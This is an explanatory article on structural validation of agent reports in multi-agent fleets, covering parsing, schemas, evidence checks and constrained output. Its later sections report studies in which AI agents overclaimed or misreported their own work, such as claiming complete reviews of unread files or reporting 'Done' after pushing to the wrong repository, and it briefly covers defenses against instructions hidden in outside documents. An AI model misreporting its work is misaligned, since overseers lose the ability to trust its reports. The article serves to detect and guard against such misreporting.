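# Checking agent reports before delivery: structural validation and the choice between fail-closed and fail-open

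## Agents that report to other agents, and the checker between them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads files, runs commands or searches the web, then uses the result to choose its next step, until it stops. Many systems now run several agents on one job. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, divides the job among subordinate agents. Each subordinate agent works on its part and then sends back a report, a message that states what it did and found. The orchestrator or a person uses the report to continue the job. Some developers add a checker, a separate program that examines each report and accepts or rejects it before it reaches the reader.

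Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how Claude's Research feature works. A lead agent analyzes the user's question, makes a plan and starts three to five subordinate agents in parallel. Each needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Anthropic learned this from early failures. After a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one agent investigated the 2021 automotive chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The output format matters most for a checker, because a program can test a report's form only if someone has specified that form beforehand.

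According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for the company's agent-building toolkit, a subordinate agent's tool calls and their results stay inside that agent, and only its final message returns to the orchestrator, the agent that started it. Designers want this because a subordinate agent can go through dozens of files while adding only one short message to the orchestrator's context window (the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once). However, the orchestrator cannot tell from the message whether the agent opened the files it describes. It could open them itself, but then it would be doing the work it delegated.

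In the agent software OpenClaw, as described in *Sub-agent announce*, a subordinate agent similarly ends with a step that announces its result. If the task requires a result, silence counts as a missing deliverable, and the requester can show the gap or retry. This rule makes a missing report easy to notice but does not help the requester tell a wrong report from a correct one.

### A fleet of 200 agents

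Suppose a company runs 200 agents under shared rules and on shared infrastructure, an arrangement called a fleet. The agents scan code repositories for vulnerable dependencies, which are outside software libraries that the company's code relies on and that have known security flaws. Each agent finishes about ten scans a day and reports on each one, so the orchestrator receives about 2,000 reports a day. Every report has the same nine fields.

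| Field | What the subordinate agent enters |
|---|---|
| schema_version | The version of the report format that it followed |
| task_id | The identifier that the orchestrator gave the task |
| commit | The identifier of the exact saved version of the code that it scanned |
| status | complete, partial or failed |
| files_expected | The number of files that the task covers |
| files_scanned | The number of files that it scanned |
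| findings | The vulnerable dependencies that it found, possibly none |
| evidence | The files and lines that support the findings |
| summary | A short account in ordinary prose |

*Sequential subagents*, a set of university course slides from UT Austin, recommends a similar receipt for handoffs, in which an agent passes a task or a report to another agent or to a human. The receipt contains a status, a claim, evidence by file and line, the commands run and any open questions. A reader can reject a handoff that lacks evidence before starting more model work. The slides also treat a partial result as valid if the status and open questions state exactly what remains. An agent in the fleet that runs out of time halfway through a large repository can therefore enter "partial" and still deliver something useful.

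Suppose a repository uses release 2.1 of a library, which has a known flaw, but an agent misreads the version as 2.4, which doesn't have the flaw, and returns an empty findings list. The orchestrator marks the repository as clean. A second agent, which schedules upgrades from the orchestrator's list, leaves the repository out. A third counts it as safe in the weekly overview for the security team. Neither of these two agents opens the code. The orchestrator's list, the upgrade schedule and the weekly overview now agree with the original report, but only because they all repeat its error.

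*Maat* (Elina, 2026) tests a checker of the same name on simulated business workflows built around this pattern. In one, a made-up discount leads to an incorrect invoice; in another, a wrong insurance amount leads to a payout with a formal explanation attached.

Other bad reports stop the next program instead of misleading it. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) attributes nearly 38% of observed task failures to parsing-related incidents, in which the next component cannot use an agent's output. Typical causes are missing fields and malformed JSON, a common text format for structured data. The figure comes from deployments of one product, IBM's multi-agent system CUGA, and may be quite different elsewhere. Still, it suggests that a simple program can detect many handoff problems.

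### How errors add up along a chain

A small error rate at each stage can become a large one when work passes through many stages. If n stages follow one another, each succeeds with probability p, and the stages fail independently, then the whole chain succeeds with probability

R = p^n

With p = 0.98 and n = 10, R is about 0.82, so a chain of ten stages that each fail in 2% of runs fails in about 18% of runs.

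*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to agents that work side by side. It defines an amplification factor, the probability that the combined result fails divided by the probability that a single agent fails. If a final step only collects the results of n independent agents, the factor cannot exceed n. For ten agents at p = 0.98, it is 0.18/0.02, or about 9. A central hub that detects some errors lowers the factor. For instance, if a checker caught half of the wrong outputs and the agents then corrected them, each stage would succeed 99% of the time and R would rise to about 0.90.

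All of these figures assume independent errors, and Elina uses the formula only as intuition, because later agents reuse what earlier agents wrote. If success means that every stage is right, reuse doesn't change R, since a run with one wrong stage has already failed. But reuse increases the number of wrong outputs in the runs that fail. With independent errors, a ten-stage run contains 0.2 wrong outputs on average (10 × 0.02). If every stage after the first error inherits it, the average rises to about 1.04, while R stays at 0.82. The inherited errors also agree with one another, so comparing the reports will not reveal them.

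Other kinds of dependence raise R. Agents that run the same model on the same instructions are likely to fail on the same inputs, which concentrates their failures in fewer runs. In the extreme case, where all ten stages fail together or not at all, R would be 0.98. Agents also sometimes repair what they receive. The model corrected several of the defects that Elina planted, so they never appeared in the output. The formula is useful for showing that chains are fragile, but a real fleet's reliability has to be measured.

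Kim, Gu, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, took such measurements with and without a central check. They tested 260 configurations of models and architectures on six benchmarks, including financial analysis and software repair, and gave single agents and teams the same amount of computation. In their "independent" architecture, several agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the "centralized" architecture, an orchestrator cross-checks the outputs before combining them. The error ratios in the third row below are calculated from the success rates in the second.

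| | Single agent | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-level error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 4.4 |
| Mean success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% |
| Task error rate relative to single agent | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Mean reasoning turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 27.7 |

Both Elina and *Biological Motifs* cite the amplification result. Kim and colleagues estimated the 17.2 for independent teams from the tokens in the execution traces, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They put the ratio of error rates on the tasks themselves at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The factor in *Biological Motifs* cannot exceed n, the number of agents, and no team had more than nine, so the 17.2 must measure something different. In Kim and colleagues' regression, the amplification factor had no significant effect on performance once they controlled for other features of coordination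 (p = 0.66).

The count of factual errors in these experiments is better evidence for checking. Teams whose outputs were verified by an orchestrator or fellow agents made 22.7% fewer such errors than single agents on average, while independent teams made 4.6% more. The reduction reached 31.4% on the financial benchmark, where the paper suggests that structured numerical outputs made verification easier. This fits the idea that a report with fixed fields is easier to check than free prose. However, the central checker was a language model that also divided up the task and combined the results, and teams with this checker used nearly four times as many reasoning turns as a single agent. The figures do not show what a separate checking program would have achieved.

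### Where the checker sits, and why outside the agent

In the scanning fleet, the most obvious place for a checker is between the subordinate agents and the orchestrator. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already has a modest checker there. According to Anthropic, it scans each subordinate agent's final message before the orchestrator reads it. The scan looks for text that imitates the system's own control tags or the start of a new turn in the conversation, and neutralizes it with a backslash. It also looks for mentions of permission settings but leaves them as they are. For control tags and permission settings, it adds a line at the top naming the patterns it matched. It never removes or rewords the subordinate agent's text. The scan protects the orchestrator from stray instructions but doesn't check whether findings are correct, so a report with a wrong version number would pass through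 unchanged.

A checker can also sit where one working agent reports to another, as when the fleet's scanners report to the agent that schedules upgrades. Elina's checker compares each handoff of this kind with a versioned record of what the workflow may do. Anthropic's toolkit lets some subordinate agents send messages directly to other named agents in the same session, and a checker that covers only reports to the orchestrator would miss those messages.

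At the last handoff, to a human, the checker may no longer have the original report, because the orchestrator may summarize what it received before it answers the user. According to the UT Austin slides, a summary of a summary keeps the conclusion, but loses source links, qualifiers and open questions first. A checker or a careful reader would need those details. The slides recommend passing along the original file's path instead of retelling its contents, and the fleet could do the same by attaching each scan report to the weekly overview.

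One practical reason to run the checker outside the agent is that an agent that crashes or reaches its turn limit cannot check its own report. In Anthropic's toolkit, the surrounding software marks the output of an agent that ran out of turns as partial, and it never delivers an API error (a failed call to the model, for instance because of a rate limit) as the agent's result. An agent can also skip a self-check, or falsely claim to have done it.

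Self-review has a further weakness even when the agent carries it out. According to the UT Austin slides, the builder's earlier choices remain in its context, and agreement is "the easy continuation." A reviewer with a fresh context is not necessarily smarter, but it has the advantage of starting from the evidence, without the builder's account of why everything is fine.

There is less agreement on whether the outside examiner should be another language model. Elina argues that a model's verdicts are themselves probabilistic and can share the failings of the agents under review, whereas a deterministic program gives the same verdict on the same report every time. Anthropic found a language model well suited to grading its research system, because research reports are free-form text and rarely have a single correct answer. A single model call, with a rubric covering factual accuracy, citations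 and completeness, agreed best with human judgments. But Anthropic was grading during evaluation, where an occasional odd verdict does little harm. In a live fleet, each verdict decides whether a reader gets a report, so a program seems the better first check. Eight of the nine fields in a scan report hold identifiers, numbers, fixed labels or lists, which a program can check easily, but it can do little with the ninth, the summary. Elina also points out that a badly configured rule will produce the same wrong verdict every time.

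Suppose the company puts such a program in front of its orchestrator. At the 2% error rate used above, 40 of the day's 2,000 reports would be wrong, and the checker would have to find them using only the nine fields in each report, without access to the scans. What can it establish from a report alone, and what should it do when it rejects one? If it can't reach a verdict, should the company withhold the report (fail-closed) or deliver it unchecked (fail-open)?

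## How a checker validates the structure of a report

The checker receives a report as a string. It must parse the string into data, check that the data has the agreed form, and pass it to the orchestrator. This process, called structural validation, covers the report's syntax, its required fields, the types and ranges of their values, and whether its parts are consistent. The order of the steps matters because each depends on the ones before it.

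| Step | What the checker does | Fault that it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limits size and nesting | Runaway output, and text that could crash the parser |
| 2 | Parses the text strictly | Truncated or malformed JSON, or prose around it |
| 3 | Refuses duplicate keys | A text that two programs would read differently |
| 4 | Checks the schema version | A report that follows outdated instructions |
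| 5 | Validates each field | Missing fields, wrong types, impossible values |
| 6 | Tests rules across fields | Values that contradict one another |
| 7 | Resolves evidence references | References to files, lines or log entries that don't exist |
| 8 | Delivers a freshly written copy | A difference between the data it tested and the text it delivers |

### From text to data

A typical scan report is a few kilobytes long, and even one with hundreds of findings is smaller than a megabyte. A larger report suggests that something went wrong in the agent. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in 2024, described models that get stuck in a loop and print technically valid output without ever closing the object. Such a run can continue until it reaches the token limit. Mulian and colleagues detect similar faults with a simple rule that flags excessive repetition of delimiters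 and escape sequences.

A checker needs to limit nesting depth as well as size. Many parsers call themselves once for every level of nesting, so a text of a hundred thousand opening brackets, which fits into 100 kilobytes, can crash them. The checker can track how many brackets are open, ignoring those inside quoted strings, before it parses the report. A scan report needs only three levels (the report, the list of findings and each finding), so a limit of ten is generous. RFC 8259, the internet standard for JSON, allows parsers to limit both size and depth.

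The checker should then parse the text strictly, even though language models sometimes put an introductory sentence before the JSON or wrap it in a Markdown code block. A parser that extracts and repairs the JSON can hide missing content. Suppose an agent reaches its output limit after writing three of seven findings, and the findings list is the last field in its report. A repairing parser adds the missing brackets and produces a valid report with three findings, whereas a strict parser rejects the text. *Structured outputs*, documentation from the model vendor SubQ, advises developers to check for refusals, incomplete responses and truncation before parsing.

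Some standard JSON parsers are less strict than their users may assume. Python's accepts the bare word NaN ("not a number"), which JSON does not allow, unless developers turn this behavior off. Every size comparison with NaN is false, so a test that rejects values below a minimum or above a maximum will let it through.

### Duplicate keys and parser disagreement

Suppose an agent starts its report with the status "partial" and later, after listing its findings, writes the status again with a different value. Without the other fields, the report looks like this:

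```json
{
  "status": "partial",
  "files_expected": 412,
  "files_scanned": 397,
  "status": "complete"
}
```

Some parsers keep the first value of a repeated field and others keep the last. If the checker keeps the first and the orchestrator keeps the last, the checker reads a partial scan of 397 files, which is acceptable, and approves the report, but the orchestrator records the same scan as complete.

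Neither program violates the standard. RFC 8259 recommends unique names within an object but doesn't require them, and it warns that software behaves unpredictably when names repeat. Many parsers return only the last value, some report an error, and others return every pair.

In 2017, the developers of the database Apache CouchDB fixed a security flaw of this kind, CVE-2017-12635. CouchDB used two parsers, and an attacker could submit a user account with two "roles" fields. The JavaScript code that validated the account read only the last field, which could be harmless. The Erlang code that later determined the user's permissions used the first, which could make the user an administrator. The same thing can happen in the scanning fleet without an attacker, because a model cannot edit a field it has already written and may write it again instead.

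The checker has to catch duplicates during parsing. Once an ordinary parser has finished, usually only one value remains, and no later test can discover that there were two. In Python, a short function is enough:

```python
def refuse_duplicates(pairs):
    result = {}
    for key, value in pairs:
        if key in result:
            raise ValueError("duplicate key: " + key)
        result[key] = value
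    return result

report = json.loads(text, object_pairs_hook=refuse_duplicates)
```

The function compares names after the parser has decoded them. JSON lets a writer replace a letter with a numeric code, so the same name can look different in two places in the raw text, and a simple text search for repeated names would miss it. When a name is repeated, the checker should reject the whole report instead of choosing a value, because nothing in the text shows which one is right.

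### The schema version and the fields

The checker looks at schema_version before the other fields because the version determines what they mean. Suppose a scan format has a whole-number field called files_scanned, which counts every file in a repository in version 1.0 but only files that declare dependencies in version 2.0. An agent that still follows the old instructions would send a valid-looking number that counts the wrong files. The checker can detect this from the version field only if the agent gets the version number and the instructions from the same source, so that nobody can update one and forget the other.

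For the fields themselves, the company can write a schema, a description of the form that the data must have. JSON Schema is a widely used language for this purpose. A schema for the scan reports could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "required": ["schema_version", "task_id", "commit", "status",
               "files_expected", "files_scanned",
               "findings", "evidence", "summary"],
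  "properties": {
    "schema_version": { "const": "2.0" },
    "task_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^scan-[0-9]{6}$" },
    "commit": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9a-f]{40}$" },
    "status": { "enum": ["complete", "partial", "failed"] },
    "files_expected": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 1000000 },
    "files_scanned": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1000000 },
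    "findings": {
      "type": "array",
      "maxItems": 500,
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "additionalProperties": false,
        "required": ["library", "version"],
        "properties": {
          "library": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 200 },
          "version": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 50 }
        }
      }
    },
    "evidence": {
      "type": "array",
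      "maxItems": 1000,
      "items": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 256,
                 "pattern": "^[^:]+:[0-9]+$" }
    },
    "summary": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 2000 }
  }
}
```

The "required" list catches missing fields, and "type" catches values such as the text "412" in place of the number 412. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives the example of a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers but may receive "2" or "two" from a model. A wrong type can stop a program, and it can also change results, because a program that compares text character by character puts "97" after "412". The "enum" line catches a status such as "done", which the orchestrator's code would not recognize. The limits on numbers catch impossible values such as −3 files. With "additionalProperties" set to false, the checker rejects any field that the format does not include.

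Mulian and colleagues instead ask a language model whether an output fits the schema in the agent's instructions. This approach may be useful when developers have described the format only in prose. If the schema is machine-readable, an ordinary program can check the output against it.

An agent that failed to download the repository has no commit to report, but this schema requires one, so the agent must either invent a 40-character value or send a report that the checker will reject. Anthropic recommends making a field optional if the task might not supply the information. SubQ points out that a required field still needs a value and suggests a fallback, such as 0 for a dollar amount that does not apply. In a scan report, 0 would be a bad fallback because it is also a possible count. The company could instead allow an explicit null for the commit when the status is "failed", which would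 distinguish an unknown value from a real one.

### Keywords that look like tests

A schema can also contain rules that no program enforces. In JSON Schema, a developer can use the "format" keyword to label a field as an email address or a date. Anthropic's Agent SDK accepts this keyword as an annotation but doesn't enforce it, so a field with the format "date" would accept the word "yesterday". A developer can add a pattern of digits and hyphens, which a full JSON Schema validator will enforce, but the pattern would still accept the 45th day of the 13th month. To catch impossible dates, the checker needs a few lines of code that try to read the value as a date.

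Before version 2.1.205, the SDK treated every schema that contained "format" as invalid and silently ignored invalid schemas, so the agent returned unstructured text. A developer who labeled one field as an email address could therefore switch off validation for the entire report. Newer versions stop the run at startup with an error message identifying the problem.

The SDK also rejects schemas that declare an edition of JSON Schema newer than draft-07. Developers can easily run into this limit because Zod, a library that can generate schemas from TypeScript code, uses the 2020-12 edition by default. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, also supports an edition newer than draft-07. A schema that works for a tool may therefore fail for the agent that uses it. Before relying on a checker, a team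 should test whether it rejects several bad reports.

### Three reports and a rule across fields

Suppose three agents in the fleet send the reports below. The fields that the table omits are valid in all three.

| | Report without a commit | Report with 397 of 412 files | Report without findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| commit | absent | present | present |
| status | complete | complete | complete |
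| files_expected | 88 | 412 | 230 |
| files_scanned | 88 | 397 | 230 |
| findings | 2 entries | 3 entries | empty list |
| Result of the schema | reject | accept | accept |
| Result of the count rule | not tested | reject | accept |

The schema catches the missing commit immediately. Without it, the orchestrator would not know which version of the code the two findings describe.

The report with 397 of 412 files passes the schema even though it contradicts itself. "Complete" is an allowed status, and both numbers are whole numbers within their ranges. Standard JSON Schema can test a value against a constant, and since draft-07 it can also make one test depend on another. For instance, it can require at least one evidence entry whenever the findings list isn't empty. But it has no keyword that compares two numbers in the same report. The checker therefore needs an extra rule:

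```python
def count_error(report):
    scanned = report["files_scanned"]
    expected = report["files_expected"]
    if scanned > expected:
        return "more files scanned than expected"
    if report["status"] == "complete" and scanned < expected:
        return "status is complete, but files are missing"
    return None
```

When the counts are 397 and 412, the function returns the message about missing files, and the checker rejects the report. The same counts would pass if the status were "partial". The rule doesn't show whether the status or one of the counts is wrong. The agent may have deliberately skipped 15 files that couldn't contain dependencies, in which case the instructions need a clearer definition of files_expected.

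The agent also supplies both numbers, so if it had entered 397 twice, the report would still pass the rule. The checker could prevent this by comparing files_expected with the orchestrator's own record of the task. This comparison is a contract rule because it uses a fact from outside the report.

The same gap occurs in Docker's *Structured output*, where a sample schema requires a list of contacts and a whole number, total_found, for how many were found. A response with three contacts and a total of five would satisfy the schema. Docker's developers could add a rule that the total must equal the length of the list, or they could drop the field and let a program count the entries. Keeping the field makes sense if a mismatch could reveal an error, for example when the agent sometimes leaves entries out of a long list.

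The report without findings correctly passes because the schema requires the findings field but allows an empty list. A report on a repository without known flaws therefore differs from one in which the agent forgot the field. If the schema required at least one finding, the checker would reject every accurate report on a clean repository, and an agent that had to try again might invent a vulnerability to pass. However, the checker would also accept the report from the agent in the earlier example that misread release 2.1 as 2.4, because it has the same form.

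### Evidence that resolves to something

In the fleet, each evidence entry is a file path and a line number, such as package-lock.json:118. The checker opens the repository at the commit in the report and looks for that line. It should use that commit instead of the newest version, because a later change may have moved the line or deleted the file. It should also refuse paths that lead outside the repository. Unlike the earlier steps, this one requires read access to the stored code.

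The small software project gzkit applies a similar test to handoff documents in Markdown. According to its *Handoff Document Validation*, the checker looks for seven required headings, then searches the evidence section for quoted strings that resemble file paths and reports any that do not exist in the repository. Because the section is free text, the checker uses a heuristic to identify paths. It ignores strings without a slash or a period, so it would miss a reference to a missing file called "Makefile". The fleet does not need this heuristic because it gives evidence its own field and a fixed pattern.

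When evidence concerns an event, such as a command that the agent ran, the report format could also accept the identifier of an entry in a log that the surrounding software writes. If the agent cannot write to this log, it cannot create an entry for a command it never ran. A report with no findings has no code to cite, but the company could require it to cite the log entry for the scan. The checker would then catch an agent that reported a clean repository without starting the scanner.

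Identifiers need the same treatment, because a task_id can have the right form and still belong to a different task. Mulian and colleagues' rule-based tool compares an agent's output with the information it received, using patterns and approximate text matching, to find details that the agent shortened, altered or invented. Approximate matching is reasonable for names and descriptions, but the checker should require an exact match for a task_id, since an identifier with one wrong digit may point to another repository's scan.

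This step catches invented and mistyped references. It does not establish that line 118 supports the finding.

### Delivering a fresh copy

Once the data has passed every test, the checker should write it out as new JSON and deliver that instead of the agent's original text. If the checker forwarded the original, the orchestrator's parser could read it differently from the checker's. The new text contains every name once and nothing outside the object. The checker does not change any values, and it can store the original text in case engineers later need to investigate the agent.

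Even after this step, the checker and the orchestrator can read a large number differently. JavaScript's ordinary numbers represent whole numbers exactly only up to about nine quadrillion, and larger ones may change when a program reads them. A Python checker could approve a 20-digit identifier that a JavaScript orchestrator then reads as a slightly different number. The fleet's schema avoids the problem by storing identifiers as text and limiting file counts to a million.

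Anthropic's SDK also separates the validated data from the agent's attempts. The agent submits its answer by calling an extra tool named StructuredOutput. If the answer doesn't match the schema, the SDK returns an error and the agent calls the tool again, so the record of one run may contain several attempts. Anthropic tells developers to read the structured_output field of the final result instead of the tool calls. That field may be absent even when the result is labeled "success", and a developer should then treat the run as a failure. In an older example, Anthropic's sample code also validates the returned data with Zod before using it.

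### Constraining the output as the model writes it

Developers can prevent many malformed reports before the checker runs by restricting what the model can write. A language model writes text in small units called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The vendor's software can convert a schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are allowed, and exclude every token that would break those rules. When the model reaches the value of the status field, for example, it can choose only among tokens that lead to "complete", "partial" or "failed". According to Sanders, the conversion slows the first request with a new schema.

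OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* promises that responses will always adhere to the developer's schema, with no missing required keys or invalid "enum" values. It lists as an advantage that developers don't need to validate or retry badly formatted responses. Anthropic likewise promises valid JSON that matches the schema. These constraints should prevent many of the parsing failures that Mulian and colleagues observed. A fleet that can use them probably should, but a company would be mistaken to remove its checker because of them.

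Vendors support only part of JSON Schema during generation. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* states that Claude's structured outputs don't support numerical or string-length constraints. According to Anthropic, most of its SDK helpers remove unsupported constraints such as "minimum" and "maxLength" from the schema, add them to the field descriptions as text, and then validate the response. During generation, the minimum of zero for files_scanned is therefore only an instruction, and the model can still write a negative count, which is detected only at validation. Developers who call the API without these helpers have to validate the response themselves.

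The report may also be incomplete, because the grammar determines which token may come next but does not ensure that the model reaches the final bracket. A model can refuse the task, reach its token limit halfway through the findings or get caught in the loop that Sanders described. In the Agent SDK, a switch to a fallback model can also retract a completed output, and the run fails if no retry replaces it.

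A badly designed constraint can also remove correct information. Anthropic warns Python developers about dictionaries, which store values under names that need not be known in advance. The SDK helper turns a dictionary field into an object with no permitted properties, so Claude can return only an empty object. Suppose the company had defined its findings as a dictionary from library names to version numbers. Every report would match the schema but contain an empty findings field, so all 200 agents would seem to find only clean repositories. Developers could catch the mistake by testing a repository with a known flaw, or by noticing that a whole day's 2,000 scans had produced no findings.

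Even a perfect grammar for the scan schema would allow the report with 397 of 412 files, because the grammar treats each count separately. It also cannot look up line 118 in the repository. A constraint covers only the model call in which the developer enabled it, but a fleet may contain agents from several vendors, older configurations, and programs that alter a report on its way. A checker at the handoff tests the report as received, regardless of which agent produced it or what changed it on the way.

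### Anthropic's financial-services example

Anthropic has published a working design in which a script checks reports in this way. *Install financial services plugins for Cowork* identifies the company's public GitHub repository for its financial-services plugins, anthropics/financial-services. *Agents for financial services* announced ten templates for work such as screening customers and closing the books each month. One compares a firm's general ledger, the main record of its accounts, with its subledgers, which contain the details. Accountants call a mismatch between them a break.

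The template's README file, *GL Reconciler*, describes several agents with different permissions. A subordinate agent, the reader, examines statements from custodians (institutions that hold a client's assets) and trading partners. Because outsiders write these documents and could hide instructions in them, the reader may only read and search files. It returns JSON with length limits, which the script validate.py checks against a schema. Another agent, the critic, compares each reported break with trusted sources. The orchestrator then passes the verified breaks to an agent that writes the final report and never opens an outside document. Changes to the ledger require human approval.

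*Design Patterns & Notable Decisions*, a third-party analysis of the repository, reproduces some of the limits in the reader's schema. An account name can have at most 64 characters, which must be letters, digits, periods, underscores, colons or hyphens. An evidence reference can have up to 256 characters and can also contain spaces, slashes and number signs. A short English sentence therefore fits in an evidence reference, although the analysis claims that an attacker's instructions in English cannot pass this filter.

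*Schema Validation*, a Thai-language guide, shows how to run the script. The user supplies a report and a schema, and the script exits with code 0 if the report is valid and 1 if it is not. In one example, the reader has entered an amount as the text "150000.50" instead of a number. The script rejects the report and prints the value, the expected type and the exact position of the error. The guide's sample schema also labels the trade date with "format": "date". As with Anthropic's SDK, whether this label has any effect depends on how a developer has configured the validator.

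A different script processes handoffs between templates. According to *Architecture*, part of the same third-party analysis, the orchestrator writes its request as JSON within its ordinary text output. The script searches the text for a request, checks that the receiving agent is on a fixed list, and validates the contents against a schema. The search resembles the lenient parsing described earlier. If the orchestrator quotes a document containing text formatted like a request, the script may mistake the quotation for a real one. A comment in the script describes this risk and recommends a dedicated tool call for production systems.

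A firm that adopts the ledger template also has to make sure that validate.py runs. *Design Patterns & Notable Decisions* explains that Anthropic's API does not enforce the reader's schema, and that the deployment script removes the schema before sending the agent's definition to the API. If the firm's software never calls validate.py, the reader will still produce reports, and nothing in them will show that they were not validated.

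## Well-formed, permitted and true: what a valid report does not prove

A report is well-formed if it passes structural validation. It is permitted if it breaks no contract rule, such as a maximum discount, and it is true if it matches what happened. A report can have one of these properties without the others.

Suppose a billing agent sends an invoice with a list price of $1,000, a discount of 40% and a total of $600. Every field has the right type, the schema allows any discount from 0 to 100%, and the total follows from the other two numbers. But the customer's contract allows a discount of at most 10%, so the invoice is well-formed but not permitted. If the agent did charge the customer $600, the invoice is still true, because it accurately describes a transaction that broke the contract.

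Suppose a scanning agent in the fleet reports that it scanned 412 of 412 files, but the log of its tool calls shows that it scanned only 397. The report is false, yet it is well-formed and breaks none of the rules described so far. Its two counts agree with each other, with the status "complete" and with the orchestrator's record of the task, which lists 412 files.

| Report | Well-formed | Permitted | True |
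|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice with a 40% discount that the customer received | yes | no | yes |
| Scan report with 412 files where the log shows 397 | yes | yes, unless a rule uses the log | no |
| Scan report that gives release 2.1 of a library as 2.4 | yes | yes | no |
| Accurate scan report without its final bracket | no | not tested | yes |

The result in the second row depends on what the company records. If its software logs every file that the scanner opens, the company can write a contract rule that compares files_scanned with the log, and the checker will reject the report. A contract rule can therefore check whether some claims are true, but only where an independent record exists. The log would not reveal the misread version number, because the agent did open the right file.

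### How often agents misreport their own work

Three groups of researchers have compared agents' reports with records of what the agents did, and all three found false reports common enough for this gap to matter.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service with 100 files and a sprint plan based on 519 documents. Each collection fit into the context window of all eight proprietary models. The researchers counted a file as touched if a tool result contained at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and acknowledged that its review was partial in only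 152. A language model sorted the reports into these groups, using the measured coverage.

If the 366 agents that touched every file and the 409 that falsely claimed to have done so had all entered "complete" in the fleet's status field, 47% of those entries would have been correct. If the 213 silent agents had also entered "complete", 37% would have been correct.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. So even a correct count of 412 files would not show that the findings list is complete. One reason is that agents can touch a file without reading all of it. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. Agents also overlooked defects they had read. In a follow-up test with a single faulty mathematical proof, some agents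 described the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. The agent that reads release 2.1 and reports 2.4 may be making a similar mistake by describing what it expects instead of what the file contains.

Smyth and colleagues built demanding tasks because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. A fleet that scans small repositories may do much better.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, instead sampled 435 reports from real coding sessions that developers had agreed to share. They compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%) and three or more in 57. The developers were early adopters working in public repositories, so the rate inside companies may differ.

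In a separate collection, the same researchers classified 339 claims that an agent retracted or corrected after a user challenged them. Of these, 235 overstated what the work had achieved, and only 11 misreported a quantity. In one overstatement, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". In one misreported quantity, an agent said the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, although it had added only four. A count rule with access to the directory would catch that error, but comparing counts with logs will probably catch only a small part of the problem. The collection includes only errors that users noticed, however, and wrong numbers may be easier or harder to notice than other errors.

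Some agents attributed a real result to the wrong object. One reported that its fix was running in production and healthy, but the health check had run on an older version of the code. Similarly, the fleet's commit field could contain a valid identifier of a real commit in the right repository even though the agent had scanned a different commit. The checker can catch this if the scanner logs the commit along with the files.

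In the third study, *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked five models to create agents from written requirements, extend existing ones, or improve their scores. For the creation and score-improvement tasks, they compared the models' final reports with the recorded actions, the delivered files and the feedback the models had received. They counted a report as unsupported only if these records contradicted it.

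| | Creating agents | Improving agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reports | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Claimed completion | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Admitted partial work or failure | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In four of the nine cases, the model vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In another, it reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own records contained scores of 36 and 22 for one of them.

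The three studies classed 55% (622 of 1,140 runs), 37% and 15% of reports as misleading. Much of the difference probably comes from how they defined "misleading". Smyth and colleagues counted silence about a gap, Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim, and Wang and colleagues required a contradiction. These figures are not estimates for the scanning fleet, whose reports are shorter and whose task is more uniform. To estimate its own rate, the company would have to compare a sample of its reports with its logs.

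### What a status of "partial" is worth

All nine contradicted reports in the audit by Wang and colleagues came from the 40 that claimed completion. If all 61 reports were equally likely to be contradicted, this would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the reports are independent, but they aren't, because the same five models wrote them all. None of the 21 admissions was contradicted, but with so few, the true rate could still be as high as 13%.

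There are still good reasons to expect the pattern. An agent has little to gain from claiming less than it did. A claim of completion also covers more of the work, so a record can contradict it in more places. The study by Smyth and colleagues cannot confirm the pattern because they used the admission category only for runs that had missed files.

For the fleet, this suggests treating the values of the status field differently. The orchestrator can usually accept "partial" and "failed" and schedule the missing work, since an error there leads only to an unnecessary scan. It should compare a "complete" report with the log, because if that report is wrong, nobody will go back to the files that were missed.

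The value "partial" is useful only if agents enter it, and in the file reviews they admitted a gap in only about one incomplete run in five. A checker can make this worse by rejecting every partial report and requesting another attempt, because an agent that cannot finish the scan can then pass only by entering "complete". Training can create a similar incentive when graders prefer confident reports. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI tried to correct this in its earlier model o3 by rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

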